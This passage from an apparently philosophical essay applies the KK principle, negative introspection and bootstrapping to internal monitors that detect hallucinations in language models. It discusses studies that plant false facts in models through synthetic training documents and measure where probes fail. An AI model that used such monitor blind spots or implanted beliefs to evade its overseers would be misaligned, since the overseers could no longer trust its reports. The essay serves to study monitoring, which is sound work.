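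A sensor that stores the hand's position to the nearest degree detects some small turns but not others of the same size. A turn from 100.1 to 100.3 degrees leaves the stored number at 100, but a turn from 100.4 to 100.6 changes it to 101, which ends the series of unnoticed steps. Williamson says that giving up the symmetry between positions looks ad hoc. It does for human eyesight, but the sensor's rounding thresholds are part of its design.

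So far the circuit knows only what is in its own register. Suppose the register holds 93 for the answer "Honolulu" and the system knows Obama was born there. The KK principle requires the system to be in a position to know that it knows his birthplace, which is different from knowing that the register holds 93. Defenders of the principle have tried to explain how a knower could get that further knowledge.

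### Knowledge as information carried under normal conditions

Robert Stalnaker's *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015) treats knowledge as information that a state carries about the world, much as the state of a measuring instrument does. In *Knowledge and Conditionals* (2019), Stalnaker rejects Descartes's picture of the mind, as Williamson does, but argues that knowledge can be luminous even if it depends on facts outside the knower. He calls his model artificial and simplified, and does not present it as a direct rebuttal of Williamson's argument about human beings. Daniel Greco defended the KK principle in a similar way in *Could KK be OK?* (2014).

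Suppose that a kitchen scale, under normal conditions, rounds the true weight to the nearest gram. When it displays 100, the weight is between 99.5 and 100.5 grams, and according to this defence that is what the scale knows. Its state leaves open every normal case in which it displays 100. The display carries the same information in all of those cases, so the scale knows the same thing in each. It therefore knows that it knows the weight is in that range, and the same reasoning applies to every further level of knowledge. Accessibility is transitive because what the scale knows depends only on the display, not on where in the range the weight lies.

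Williamson's models of inexact knowledge differ on this point. Salow gives an example in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*. You count the people in a lecture room and get 350, knowing that you could easily miscount by 5. If the count is right, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people. If there are really 345, you know only that there are between 340 and 360, because someone who has already miscounted by 5 could easily have miscounted by 10. The KK principle therefore fails when the count is right, because for all you know there are 345 people, and in that case you would not know that there are between 345 and 355.

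Which model fits a device depends on how its errors arise. A scale whose only error comes from rounding to the nearest gram is never off by more than half a gram, and an error of half a gram does not make a larger one any more likely. But if a clock that gradually loses time is five seconds slow, it could easily have been six seconds slow. Some instruments, such as the scale, therefore seem to satisfy the KK principle as long as conditions stay normal.

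Williamson's main objection concerns that qualification. The defence assumes that whatever is normally the case is also normally normal, but Williamson replies that what counts as normal changes. When it had only recently become normal for women to vote, someone might have found this refreshing because it was not yet normal for it to be normal. One could count a case as normal whenever it meets its own standards, but this would include worlds very unlike ours, and a state would then carry too little information. Applying our standards everywhere would give the wrong results for worlds where other conditions are normal.

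An instrument's maker could try to avoid this problem by specifying the normal conditions once and for all. Suppose the scale's specification allows a slope of up to 2 degrees. At 1.9 degrees, the scale knows the weight and, on the information account, knows that it knows. But it cannot measure the slope, and it could easily have stood at 2.1 degrees, where it might have displayed the same number without knowing the weight. Anyone who thinks knowledge must be safe will deny that the scale at 1.9 degrees knows that it knows, because it now needs a margin for error in the conditions rather than in the weight.

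Williamson also objects that the account takes self-reading for granted. A state trivially carries the information that one is in it, but one may still be unable to read that information. Your body carries exact information about its own blood pressure, yet you still have to measure it. Even if your brain contained a perfect image of the clock, you would still have to tell the time from it. The circuit with the light meets this objection for a single number, because one of its parts reads that number. A language model's activations are much harder to read, and only experiments can show how accurate the model's own reports of them are.

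### A separate faculty for self-knowledge

Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, defends the KK principle differently, building on earlier work with Jérôme Dokic. He distinguishes perceptual knowledge, such as what one knows by sight, from reflective knowledge, which includes knowledge of what one can see. Perceptual knowledge requires a margin for error, but he argues that reflective knowledge need not add another.

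This blocks Williamson's argument about the 600-inch tree, in which a man who cannot distinguish heights an inch apart seems able to rule out every height in turn. On Dokic and Egré's account, the man reasons as follows:

1. He knows by sight that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. He knows by reflection that he knows this by sight.
3. He also knows by reflection that if he can see that the tree is not 0 inches tall, it is not 1 inch tall either.
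4. He concludes, by reflection, that the tree is not 1 inch tall.

To rule out 2 inches in the same way, he would have to know by sight that the tree is not 1 inch tall. He knows it only by reflection, so the deduction stops. Egré compares this to a visual illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

Josh Snyder objected that people seem to perceive the limits of their own sight, for example when they find at an eye test that they cannot read letters below a certain size. Egré replies that the experience is visual but the judgement about its limits is not. To explain how reflection could work without a margin, he points to the direct step from seeing that it is raining to judging "I see that it is raining". Hannes Leitgeb suggested that two mental systems might be "tuned" to each other, so that both change at the same moment. Egré thinks such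 tuning is more likely between knowing and knowing that one knows than between a feeling and knowledge of that feeling. Like Leitgeb, he regards the question as partly empirical.

Engineers can build this kind of tuning into a machine by having a monitor copy a register exactly. That would tune the monitor to the system's belief, but the same belief can be knowledge in one case and not in another. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, illustrate the problem with Mr Magoo, who judges the heights of trees to within 5 inches. Facing a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily form the same belief about a 98-inch tree, and it would be true, but he would know only that the tree was at least 93 inches tall. If he added that he knew the tree was at least 95 inches tall, he would be right about the first tree but wrong about the second. Das and Salow,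 who defend the KK principle, find it unclear whether Dokic and Egré think that reflective beliefs need not be safe, or that they can be safe without a margin.

Denis Bonnay suggested a way to combine inexact knowledge with introspection in a single logic, and he and Egré developed it in *Inexact Knowledge with Introspection* (2009). Suppose a temperature scale runs from 0 to 4, and a woman feels cold only at 0 and 1 but cannot distinguish neighbouring values. At 0 she knows that she feels cold. At 1 she does not, because she cannot rule out 2. Under the usual rule, she does not know at 0 that she knows, because she cannot rule out being at 1, where she would not know. Under Bonnay's rule, we determine what she knows about her own knowledge by returning to her actual value. At 0 she knows that she feels cold, so she also knows that she knows.

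The rule shows that a margin for error and the KK principle can hold together. It does not explain how the woman could tell that she is at 0 rather than 1. It implies more self-knowledge than most defenders of the KK principle want, because it also makes negative introspection true, so that at 1 she knows that she does not know. Egré finds this plausible for someone concentrating on how cold she feels, but not for people with false beliefs. He also notes that the logic does not guarantee that what is "known" is true, and describes it primarily as a logic of introspective belief.

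### Inferring "I know that p" from p

Das and Salow's own answer to the problem of Mr Magoo starts from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take an address book. They go through their friends one by one, recall where each lives, and conclude that they know all the addresses. They answer a question about their own knowledge by thinking about their friends. Following the philosopher Alex Byrne, Das and Salow express this method as a rule: if p, believe that you know that p. A person who applies the rule *follows* it if they know that p, but only *tries to follow* it if they merely believe that p. Anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief, because they do know that p.

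The belief must also be safe, and Das and Salow argue that only false beliefs formed on the same basis can make it unsafe. Someone who hears a reliable doorbell can know that there is a visitor, even if somebody could easily have told them so by mistake when nobody was there. Magoo follows the rule with the 100-inch tree but only tries to follow it with the 98-inch tree. If the basis of his belief that he knows is following the rule, the error about the shorter tree has a different basis and does not make his belief unsafe. If the basis is trying to follow the rule, the error has the same basis and his belief is unsafe. Das and Salow argue for the first description, partly because they think we should describe the basis of a belief in the same way whichever rule of inference produced it.

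Das and Salow do not claim that everyone who knows something can use the rule. A person may lack the concept of knowledge, may know a phone number only in the sense that they can dial it without thinking, or may lose confidence as soon as they ask themselves whether they really know. But Das and Salow point out that the same obstacles can stop people from deducing obvious consequences of what they know, and most philosophers still accept some version of the principle that people can extend their knowledge by deduction.

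Williamson replies that having the same basis is a transitive relation, so the defence assumes transitivity. In the clock example, if beliefs formed at hand positions one degree apart always have the same basis, then after 180 such steps, beliefs formed when the hand points in opposite directions also have the same basis. We would then have to judge a belief by errors in a very different case. If every position gives a different basis, we compare each belief only with itself, and any true belief looks reliable. Williamson concludes that we should compare beliefs formed in *similar* ways. Similarity is not transitive, so the defence of the KK principle no longer works.

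Even if Das and Salow are right, their rule would make a poor monitor. Suppose a program added "I know this" to every answer. It would follow the rule when it knew the answer and only try to follow it when it did not, but it would perform the same operation in both cases. Its correct reports might count as knowledge of its own knowledge, but a user could not tell them from the incorrect ones.

### Unlimited layers for some knowledge

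In *Iterated Knowledge*, Goldstein (2024) rejects the KK principle but thinks that people often have "omega knowledge", which means they know something, know that they know it, and so on without end. Williamson's approach leaves little room for this in the lecture-room example. If your count of 350 is right, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people, but the narrowest range you know that you know is 340 to 360. Each further layer of knowledge widens the range by 5 on both sides, so you cannot omega know any limited range.

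Goldstein argues that this would make much ordinary behaviour impermissible. You may drive only if you are sober. If you have had two beers and do not know whether you are sober, you may not drive, even if you are in fact sober. So you may drive only if you know that you are sober. Goldstein applies the same reasoning to this stricter rule and concludes that you may drive only if you know that you know you are sober, and eventually only if you omega know it. He argues that assertion works the same way, which would explain why it sounds odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is".

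He develops three theories that allow for omega knowledge without the KK principle, and Salow applies each of them to the lecture room:

- *Reflective luminosity:* if you know that you know something, you omega know it. With a correct count, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people without knowing that you know it, but you omega know that there are between 340 and 360.
- *Fragility:* if you know something, then for all you know, you omega know it. If your count is wrong by at most 5, you omega know that there are between 345 and 355 people. If it is wrong by 6, you know that the true number is within 11 of your count, but you do not know that you know this.
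- *Variable margins:* the margin shrinks as the error in your count grows. If it reaches zero at an error of 25, further layers can never widen the range to more than 25 on either side of your count.

Goldstein thinks that the best theory will include only one of these principles, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

Salow objects that extra layers of "I know that I know" need not make knowledge any better. Suppose you are the fire-safety officer for the lecture room, which may hold at most 355 people. You correctly count 350, so on Williamson's approach you know that the room is within the limit, but you do not know that you know. A trustworthy oracle then tells you that you did not miscount by 1 to 5. From this and what you already knew, you can infer that there are exactly 350 people, and you can now add many layers of "I know that I know". But the oracle would have said the same if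 there had been 356 people or more, so it has given you no new reason to think that the room is within the limit, and if you should have recounted before, you still should.

Salow changes the example to answer the objection that the announcement undermines your original count, because it rules out many cases in which the room is within the limit and none in which it is not. In the new version, the oracle also says that you did not overcount and did not miscount by 6 or 7. The probability that there are between 345 and 355 people then rises from about 91.9% to 94.0%, so the announcement no longer gives you a reason to give up what you knew.

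Salow makes the same point about parachutes. Each skydiver has a main parachute and a backup, and a guardian angel removes every pack in which exactly one of them is defective. A skydiver with two working parachutes could then not easily have had only one, and so is "safely safe". But the angel leaves the packs in which both are defective, so skydiving is no safer than before. Likewise, adding a monitor to check another monitor makes the answers more trustworthy only if it helps to rule out cases in which they are false.

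Salow thinks his argument supports the KK principle. If extra layers make no difference to how good knowledge is, a theory on which all knowledge has every layer loses nothing important. Someone who rejects the principle can accept the example and conclude that layers of knowledge matter less than philosophers supposed.

### Where the margin returns in a learned system

The circuit with the light has no margin because it reads a stored number and switches sharply. Monitors for language models are rarely this simple, and they can have a margin for several reasons.

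Many monitors are learned, and their scores vary smoothly with their inputs. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 1.39 gives a score of 0.80, and a total of 1.33 gives 0.79. Slightly different activations therefore produce slightly different scores, which is what Srinivasan assumes about human confidence. A designer can add a switch that flips when the score crosses 0.80, but the score need not cross 0.80 at the point where the system's answers stop being knowledge.

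A computer can read the probability of the next token exactly, but a monitor that checks whether repeated answers agree must estimate that agreement from a limited sample. Suppose the monitor samples ten answers and reports high confidence if at least eight match the model's usual one. If the model gives that answer 80% of the time, the monitor will report high confidence in about 68% of tests. If the model gives it 75% of the time, that figure only falls to about 53%. Even if the monitor counts its ten answers perfectly, it can't reliably distinguish these two cases.

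Changes in wording matter because safety depends on what would have happened in similar cases. A model might correctly answer "Where was Obama born?" but say "Chicago" when asked "Which city is Obama from originally?" Its correct answer to the first question could then easily have been wrong, and the number stored for that question might not show this. A system could check internally by asking itself other versions of the question, but it could try only some of them.

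The state may also be an unreliable indicator of what it represents. A digital thermometer can read its own display value exactly while its sensor drifts from the true temperature. If it is already wrong by one degree, it could easily have been wrong by slightly more, so it resembles the clock that loses time rather than the ideal kitchen scale. A probe's score can likewise become unreliable on questions unlike its training questions, and reading the score perfectly would not reveal this.

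### What an exact reading leaves out

A system can read its own state exactly and still be unable to tell whether that state amounts to knowledge. Suppose again that its register holds 93 for "Honolulu". Whether the system knows Obama's birthplace depends on whether he was born there and whether it could easily have answered wrongly, perhaps because slightly different training text would have led it to say "Chicago". The system cannot determine either from the number 93, and a more precise reader would still read 93.

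This limit remains even if Stalnaker and Greco are right that instruments can satisfy the KK principle. On a steep slope, the kitchen scale might display 100 grams when the true weight is 110. On the simplest version of the information account, a device in abnormal conditions knows nothing, so the scale satisfies the KK principle only trivially. But negative introspection fails, as Williamson points out. The scale does not know that conditions are normal, because they are not. Since its state is the same as in a normal case, it also does not know that it lacks this knowledge. A language model's confident error would be the same kind of failure if the model's internal state was one that normally accompanies a right answer.

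## Which errors no internal monitor could catch

From outside, a failure of the KK principle looks like Radford's quiz contestant Albert, who answers correctly but thinks he is guessing. A monitor that approved only answers it could certify as known would withhold some right answers or attach a needless "I'm not sure" to them. The KK failure would not make it approve a hallucination, because the principle concerns only what a system knows, and nobody can know a falsehood.

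A missed hallucination is a failure of negative introspection. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago does not know this, because it is false. To detect the error from inside, the model would have to recognise that it does not know. A system could satisfy the KK principle and still fail to do this, because the principle only requires that when a system knows something, it knows that it knows it.

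Computer scientists nevertheless often assume negative introspection. Halpern notes in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996) that researchers on distributed systems and game theory routinely use a logic that includes it. The lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* describe a case in which the assumption is reasonable. A database receives sentences through a perfectly reliable channel, so it never stores a false one, and we count it as knowing whatever follows from what it stores. It can find out both what it knows and what it does not know by scanning its contents. But the scan does not test whether the channel is reliable, so if a false sentence got in, the database would list it among the things it knew. Language models learn from text that is not guaranteed to be true.

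### Stalnaker's proof

Stalnaker's *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006) gives a short argument against negative introspection. He uses "belief" in a strong sense, close to certainty, so that anyone who believes p also believes that they know p. Suppose a system is certain of p, where p is the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

1. The system believes p, so it also believes that it knows p.
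2. Since p is false, the system does not know p.
3. Suppose it knew that it did not know p. Knowing something involves believing it, so the system would believe that it did not know p.
4. It would then believe both that it knows p and that it does not.

A system with consistent beliefs therefore cannot know that it does not know p. The proof does not rely on similar cases, small steps or limited powers of discrimination, so it needs no margin for error. Reading its own beliefs more precisely would not help the system, because it would only find that it was certain of p.

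The proof does not use the KK principle either. Stalnaker rejects negative introspection but provisionally accepts KK. *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection* (Klein, Roy and Gratzl, 2018) shows that removing KK from his system does not change its logic of belief.

Halpern traces the reasoning to Wolfgang Lenzen, who published it in 1978. It shows that if negative introspection and the other assumptions all held, nobody could have a false belief. People do have false beliefs, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Lenzen and Stalnaker reject negative introspection, but Halpern describes two other solutions, both of which matter for monitors.

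One response to Stalnaker's proof is to deny that believers always think they know. A man may believe that a shop is open while admitting that he doesn't know. If the shop turns out to be shut, his belief was false, but he knew that he didn't know. The proof therefore applies only to false beliefs that the believer takes to be knowledge.

The other is to deny that knowing something always involves believing it, at least when the knowledge is about one's own knowledge. Halpern counts a system as knowing whatever is true in every situation compatible with the information it has received. Suppose that this information leaves open whether p is true, but the system is certain of p. The system then counts as knowing that it does not know p, even though it is certain that it does. Similarly, a language model might give an answer with full confidence while its activations still contained grounds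 for doubt. A separate monitor that read those grounds could flag the answer.

The proof concerns a single set of beliefs, but a probe's output does not have to match the beliefs of the model it reads. The probe can mark "Chicago" as false while the model remains certain of it, and neither contradicts itself. Showing that no monitor of any kind could detect an error therefore requires a different argument.

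For a system that relies on its own beliefs, though, Stalnaker's assumptions give an exact boundary. Klein, Roy and Gratzl set out a theorem equivalent to the claim that the system knows it does not know p exactly when it is not certain of p. The proof above covers the case in which it is certain. If it is not certain, it knows this, since Stalnaker assumes that believers always know what they believe. On his account knowledge requires certainty, so the system can infer that it does not know p. Such a system would therefore recognise its ignorance behind all the answers it gave without certainty, but behind no others.

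### What margins for error add

Not knowing also has a boundary, where negative introspection can fail, but in the numerical model none of these failures involves a hallucination. Condition C holds from 50 upwards and the margin is 5, so negative introspection fails at values from 50 to 54. C is true at all of those values, so asserting C there would not be a hallucination. At 49, where C is false, the system cannot rule out any value from 44 to 54. It would not know C at any of them, so it is in a position to know that it does not know C. The same holds wherever C is false, as long as the margin is the same everywhere.

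Margins of error do produce missed errors if their size varies. Suppose that C is true from 50 upwards and that the system is worse at judging low values, with a margin of 5 below 50 and a margin of 2 from 50 upwards. It then knows C only from 52 upwards. At 49 it does not know C, but it cannot rule out values up to 54, and it would know C at 52, 53 and 54. It therefore cannot rule out that it knows C. The same is true at 47 and 48, but not at 46. If the system asserts C at 47, 48 or 49, it states a falsehood and cannot know that it does not know C.

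These errors all lie close to the boundary, and a more accurate system would make fewer of them. Stalnaker's proof applies to errors at any distance from the boundary, including when a system is certain the value is 100 and it is 0.

### Answers that share an internal state

If an answer could be true or false while everything an internal monitor can read stayed the same, the monitor would give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one. A partly random monitor would still be equally likely to approve the answer in either case. *The Verification Tax* relies on the same reasoning, applied to calibration rather than single answers.

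An election can make a model's answer wrong without changing anything inside the model. Suppose a town's new mayor takes office on a Tuesday, and someone asks a model who the mayor is, once on Monday and once on Wednesday. The model finished training months earlier, so its weights are the same on both days. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model performs the same computation twice and names the same person, correctly on Monday and wrongly on Wednesday. A monitor that could read every activation without error would find no difference between the two runs. Putting the date in the prompt would change the input, but the date alone does not reveal whether the town has a new mayor. Longer reasoning would not help either, because it would start from the same state on both days.

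Suppose 1,000 answers share one state, meaning that everything the monitor can read is the same for all of them, and 930 are true and 70 are false. If the monitor accepts them all, it misses 70 errors. If it rejects them all, it loses 930 true answers. Rejecting half at random would, on average, catch 35 errors and lose 465 true answers. In general, rejecting a fraction r at random leads to an average of 70 + 860r mistakes, counting both missed errors and lost true answers, so no policy averages fewer than 70.

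Accepting every answer makes the fewest mistakes, but rejecting them all is better once a missed error does more than about 13 times the harm of a lost true answer (930/70). The monitor could also label every answer "93%", but that would not identify the 70 false ones, and someone would have had to check answers to get the figure.

The same reasoning gives a floor for any mixture of states. Let q be the chance that an answer is true, given the state. A monitor that accepts answers in that state is wrong with probability 1 − q, and one that rejects them is wrong with probability q. The best it can do is the smaller of the two, min(q, 1 − q). Averaged over all the answers a system gives, the lowest possible rate of mistakes is the expected value of min(q, 1 − q), which statisticians call the Bayes error rate. Here is an example with three states:

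| State | Answers | True answers | Best verdict | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 930 | Accept | 70 missed errors |
| B | 600 | 600 | Accept | 0 |
| C | 400 | 100 | Reject | 100 lost true answers |

The best possible monitor makes 170 mistakes in 2,000 answers, or 8.5%. It is still useful because it catches 300 of the 370 false answers. The 70 it misses are all in state A, where most answers are true. A monitor with less access can do no better. For example, if it could not distinguish state B from state C, its best option would be to accept all 1,000 answers in those two states, of which 700 are true. It would then make 300 mistakes on them instead of 100.

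### Whether true and false answers really share a state

One objection is that real models rarely, if ever, give two different answers from exactly the same state. For instance, a model answers the questions about where Obama taught and where he was born from different states. If every answer has its own state, then each state goes with one answer that is either true or false, so every q is 0 or 1 and the floor falls to zero.

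If no true answer shares its activations with a false one, a perfect monitor could exist. It would be a list of all the states with the right verdict next to each, but somebody would need to know which answers were true to write it. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 answers by their activations and happens to put the 930 true ones in one group and the 70 false ones in the other. It still couldn't determine from the activations which group was which. The smaller group might instead have been answers about obscure people, or answers in French. If the facts were reversed, so that the 930 were false and the 70 true, the same model would have the same activations and the program would form the same two groups.

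This is the same-state argument again, applied to the whole model instead of a single answer. One could guess that the larger group is the true one, but this assumes that the model is good, which is part of what the monitor was supposed to determine.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, show how easily a difference between internal states can have a source other than truth. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a model by training it further on artificial documents that treated each one as established. They then used labels to train probes to detect whatever separated falsehoods from truths, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the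 researchers suspect that the probes relied on this. The researchers had included planted truths to stop the probes from simply detecting artificial origins. When they left those truths out, the probes picked out some of the falsehoods more easily.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether a detector can learn if a model produces falsehoods without seeing statements labelled as false. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector knows the list but not which world is actual. It receives true statements about the actual world one at a time, and after each one it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards. Karbasi and colleagues prove that it can succeed exactly when it could work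 out which world is actual. Earlier work by Dana Angluin implies that this is impossible for most lists of worlds. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed.

A simple case shows why the labels matter. Suppose people can live to any age, and a club admits either people of any age or only people up to some age limit. According to a model, there is no limit. The detector receives the members' ages one at a time. However many it has received, the limit could be the age of the oldest member so far. If the detector ever settles on the conclusion that the model is right, it would have reached the same conclusion had the limit been the age of the oldest member seen by then. But if it also receives the ages of people the club turned away, a single refusal proves the model wrong. If there is no limit, there are no refusals, and the detector can keep guessing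 that the model is right.

The theorem is about an idealised detector that judges whether a model ever states a falsehood, not whether a particular answer is false. It also does not rule out detectors that make further assumptions about what true statements look like. But the detector in the theorem has more information than an internal monitor, because somebody has given it true statements about the world.

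Logic is one way to find errors without labels. If a model gives ten different dates for the same person's birthday, at least nine are wrong, whatever the true date is.

### Sorting the errors

No internal monitor could detect a false answer if it fits everything else in the model and the model would have been in the same state had the answer been true. A good enough monitor could detect a false answer when something else in the model conflicts with it, or when the model contains signs of uncertainty about it.

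| Kind of answer | Could an internal monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| Unstable guess | Yes, with present methods |
| Falsehood that conflicts with other things the model holds | Often, though the conflict may not show which claim is false |
| False association, such as Obama and Chicago | Present methods usually fail; a better reader might succeed if the model also holds the right answer |
| Falsehood repeated throughout the training text | Not even in principle, if nothing in the text points the other way |
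| Fact that changed after training | Not even in principle |
| Answer that is right by luck | Only if the model was unsure of it |

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Semantic entropy detected the inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On the self-consistent errors, its AUROCs were between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing. The second result is almost true by definition, because semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers and these errors show none.

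Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated questioning may therefore fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors.

**False associations.** Even a perfectly consistent error can be detectable in principle. Tan and colleagues also tested probes trained on labelled answers. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors. That was lower than on inconsistent errors but well above chance, so the models' states contained some sign of many of these mistakes. Labelled probes do much worse on errors like "Chicago", where Cheang and colleagues found them only somewhat better than chance.

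Probes became more accurate when Tan and colleagues let them read the activations of a second model as it processed the same answer. Different models tend to make different mistakes. Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The second model is an outside check, so the improvement does not show whether the first model's states lacked the necessary information or the probes failed to read it.

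A model might say that Obama was born in Chicago even though it has learned from some texts that he was born in Honolulu, because the association with Chicago is stronger. The model then still contains the right answer, and a better monitor might find the conflict. If the model has learned only that Obama and Chicago go together, its internal state would be the same wherever he was born, so a monitor could learn at most how often associations of that strength are right.

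No internal monitor could catch a falsehood repeated throughout the training text. If every surviving account of a battle gave the wrong year because they all copied the same chronicle, a model trained on those accounts would have exactly the same weights as one trained on the same accounts in a world where the chronicler got the year right. No monitor could tell the two cases apart, and neither could a historian who had only those accounts.

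Training text is seldom so uniform. Popular misconceptions usually appear alongside attempts to correct them, which may leave traces in a model. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to get models to repeat common human falsehoods. Token probabilities hardly distinguished false answers from true ones (AUROC 0.54), and five detectors that use internal states were also near chance. But another detector, DRIFT, which learns which changes between a model's layers are informative, reached 0.729. Some of these errors can therefore be detected internally, even though weaker methods miss them.

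The facts that Slocum and colleagues planted come closer to the case of the battle. Their main experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts) and 40,000 artificial documents for each planted fact. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Even the more demanding probes, which used labels for other planted facts, missed every falsehood about events after the model's original training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. They also missed three of the five about earlier events. The model had little or no knowledge that contradicted these claims. The probes could find only simple, linear patterns, so a more powerful probe might have done better, but these misses are what one would expect if the model contained no sign that the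 claims were false.

Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model to believe six falsehoods, including that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and asked it to think critically, in some cases for up to 30 steps. None of the ways they extended its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs either. In one case the model recalled that 350 °F was the usual advice, considered both temperatures and chose 450 °F.

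**Facts that changed after training.** In the mayor example, a model can learn that towns change their mayors and sensibly add a warning to every answer about who holds office. But the warning applies equally to answers that are still correct. Someone has to check a current source to find out which answers are out of date.

A monitor that is supposed to report knowledge should not approve answers that are right only by luck, even though they are not hallucinations. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday correctly, its other guesses will differ, which reveals that it was guessing. Luck is harder to detect when the model is confident. *Epistemic Logic* gives the example of someone who looks at the only real barn in a valley full of fakes. They correctly believe that it is a barn, but they seem not to know it, because they could so easily have been looking at a fake, and they can't see anything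 that would reveal this. A model would be in a similar position if it had learned a correct date from a website that got most other dates wrong.

The barn example also shows that negative introspection fails even if it is restricted to truths. The person looking at the barn fails to know something true and cannot tell that they do not know it.

Monitors for truth and monitors for knowledge can therefore disagree. If the 70 false answers in the earlier example count as similar to the 930 true ones, each true answer could easily have been false, so none of them counts as knowledge under a strict safety requirement. A monitor that marked all 1,000 as "not known" would be right every time, but anyone who discarded the answers it marked would lose 930 correct ones.

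Among the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted in models, those that contradicted a model's other basic knowledge were the easiest to expose. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used this false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

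Conflicts among a model's answers can show that something is wrong even when the correct answers are unknown. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes an audit of a commercial model that returns probabilities. The auditors asked separately about three mutually exclusive labels, and the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, when they should never exceed 1. But Kato also proves that one cannot trace such a fault to a particular answer without making assumptions about the others. Checks of this kind also miss any false belief that is fully consistent with everything else the model says, however large the error.

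Training can also remove an internal sign of conflict. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in a model's prompt and translated its activations into words. At first, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often than for true statements. The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, stating each fact in the prompt before the document. After that, new false statements in the same part of the prompt produced no more of these words than true ones did. Other traces of the conflict may have survived, since the method detects only one sign of disbelief and the trained model still abandoned many of the claims when the researchers challenged it over several turns.

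## Why a system cannot measure its own accuracy without labelled answers

A monitor that misses some errors can still be useful if people know how often it is wrong. For example, if they know that 93% of the answers it approves are true, they can decide whether that is good enough for their purpose. The easiest way to get this figure would be to let the system review its own record. Jonathan Vogel published a well-known example of such a review in 2000.

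Roxanne reads the fuel gauge in her car every day and believes what it shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. One day it reads "full". She notes the reading, believes that the tank is full, and deduces that the reading matches the contents of the tank. The next day it reads "half full" and she reasons the same way. After many days she has a long record of matches and no mismatches, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

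Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. Her mistake is harder to identify. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, and deduction and generalising from a long record usually are too, so every step she takes seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify someone's beliefs before they have justification for thinking the source reliable.

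### An investigation that could not have gone badly

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that Roxanne's investigation could never have counted against the gauge. She compares each reading only with a belief that she took from the same reading, so a broken gauge would have given her an equally perfect record. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, which he defines by three conditions:

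- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing a certain claim.
- They know in advance that the investigation will not justify them in rejecting it.
- They know in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify them in believing it.

He argues that a correct theory of justification will not allow such investigations, except in a few special cases, such as those involving memory loss. In one of his examples, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is not. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

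The problem remains in Titelbaum's version of the case, where Roxanne does not have to infer general reliability from many matches. Suppose she knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she believes a single reading, and therefore counts it as a match, she can "prove" that the gauge is always right.

Measuring the fuel with a dipstick would test the gauge, because the two might disagree. A gauge that went blank whenever it broke would also allow a test to some extent, since any reading would rule out that fault. Similarly, contradictory answers can show, without any outside source, that a model has made a mistake. But consistent answers, like Roxanne's matches, don't test the model's accuracy if it would have been just as consistent when wrong.

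Titelbaum also proves that no-lose investigations such as bootstrapping would be impossible if people had negative introspection, meaning that they could always tell when they lacked justification. Suppose that Roxanne's procedure left her without justification for trusting the gauge. She would notice this and, knowing that a reliable gauge would have given her justification, infer that hers was unreliable. But she knows in advance that the procedure cannot lead her to that conclusion, so it would have to justify her in trusting the gauge whether or not the gauge was reliable. If she could foresee that, she would have been justified before she began, and she was not. The proof assumes that people are justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs, and that justifiably expecting to be justified later is enough to be justified now.

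Someone with a broken gauge usually cannot tell that her beliefs about the tank are unjustified. A model that makes a confident error is in the same position, so its review of its own record would look as good as an accurate model's.

### How reliabilists reply

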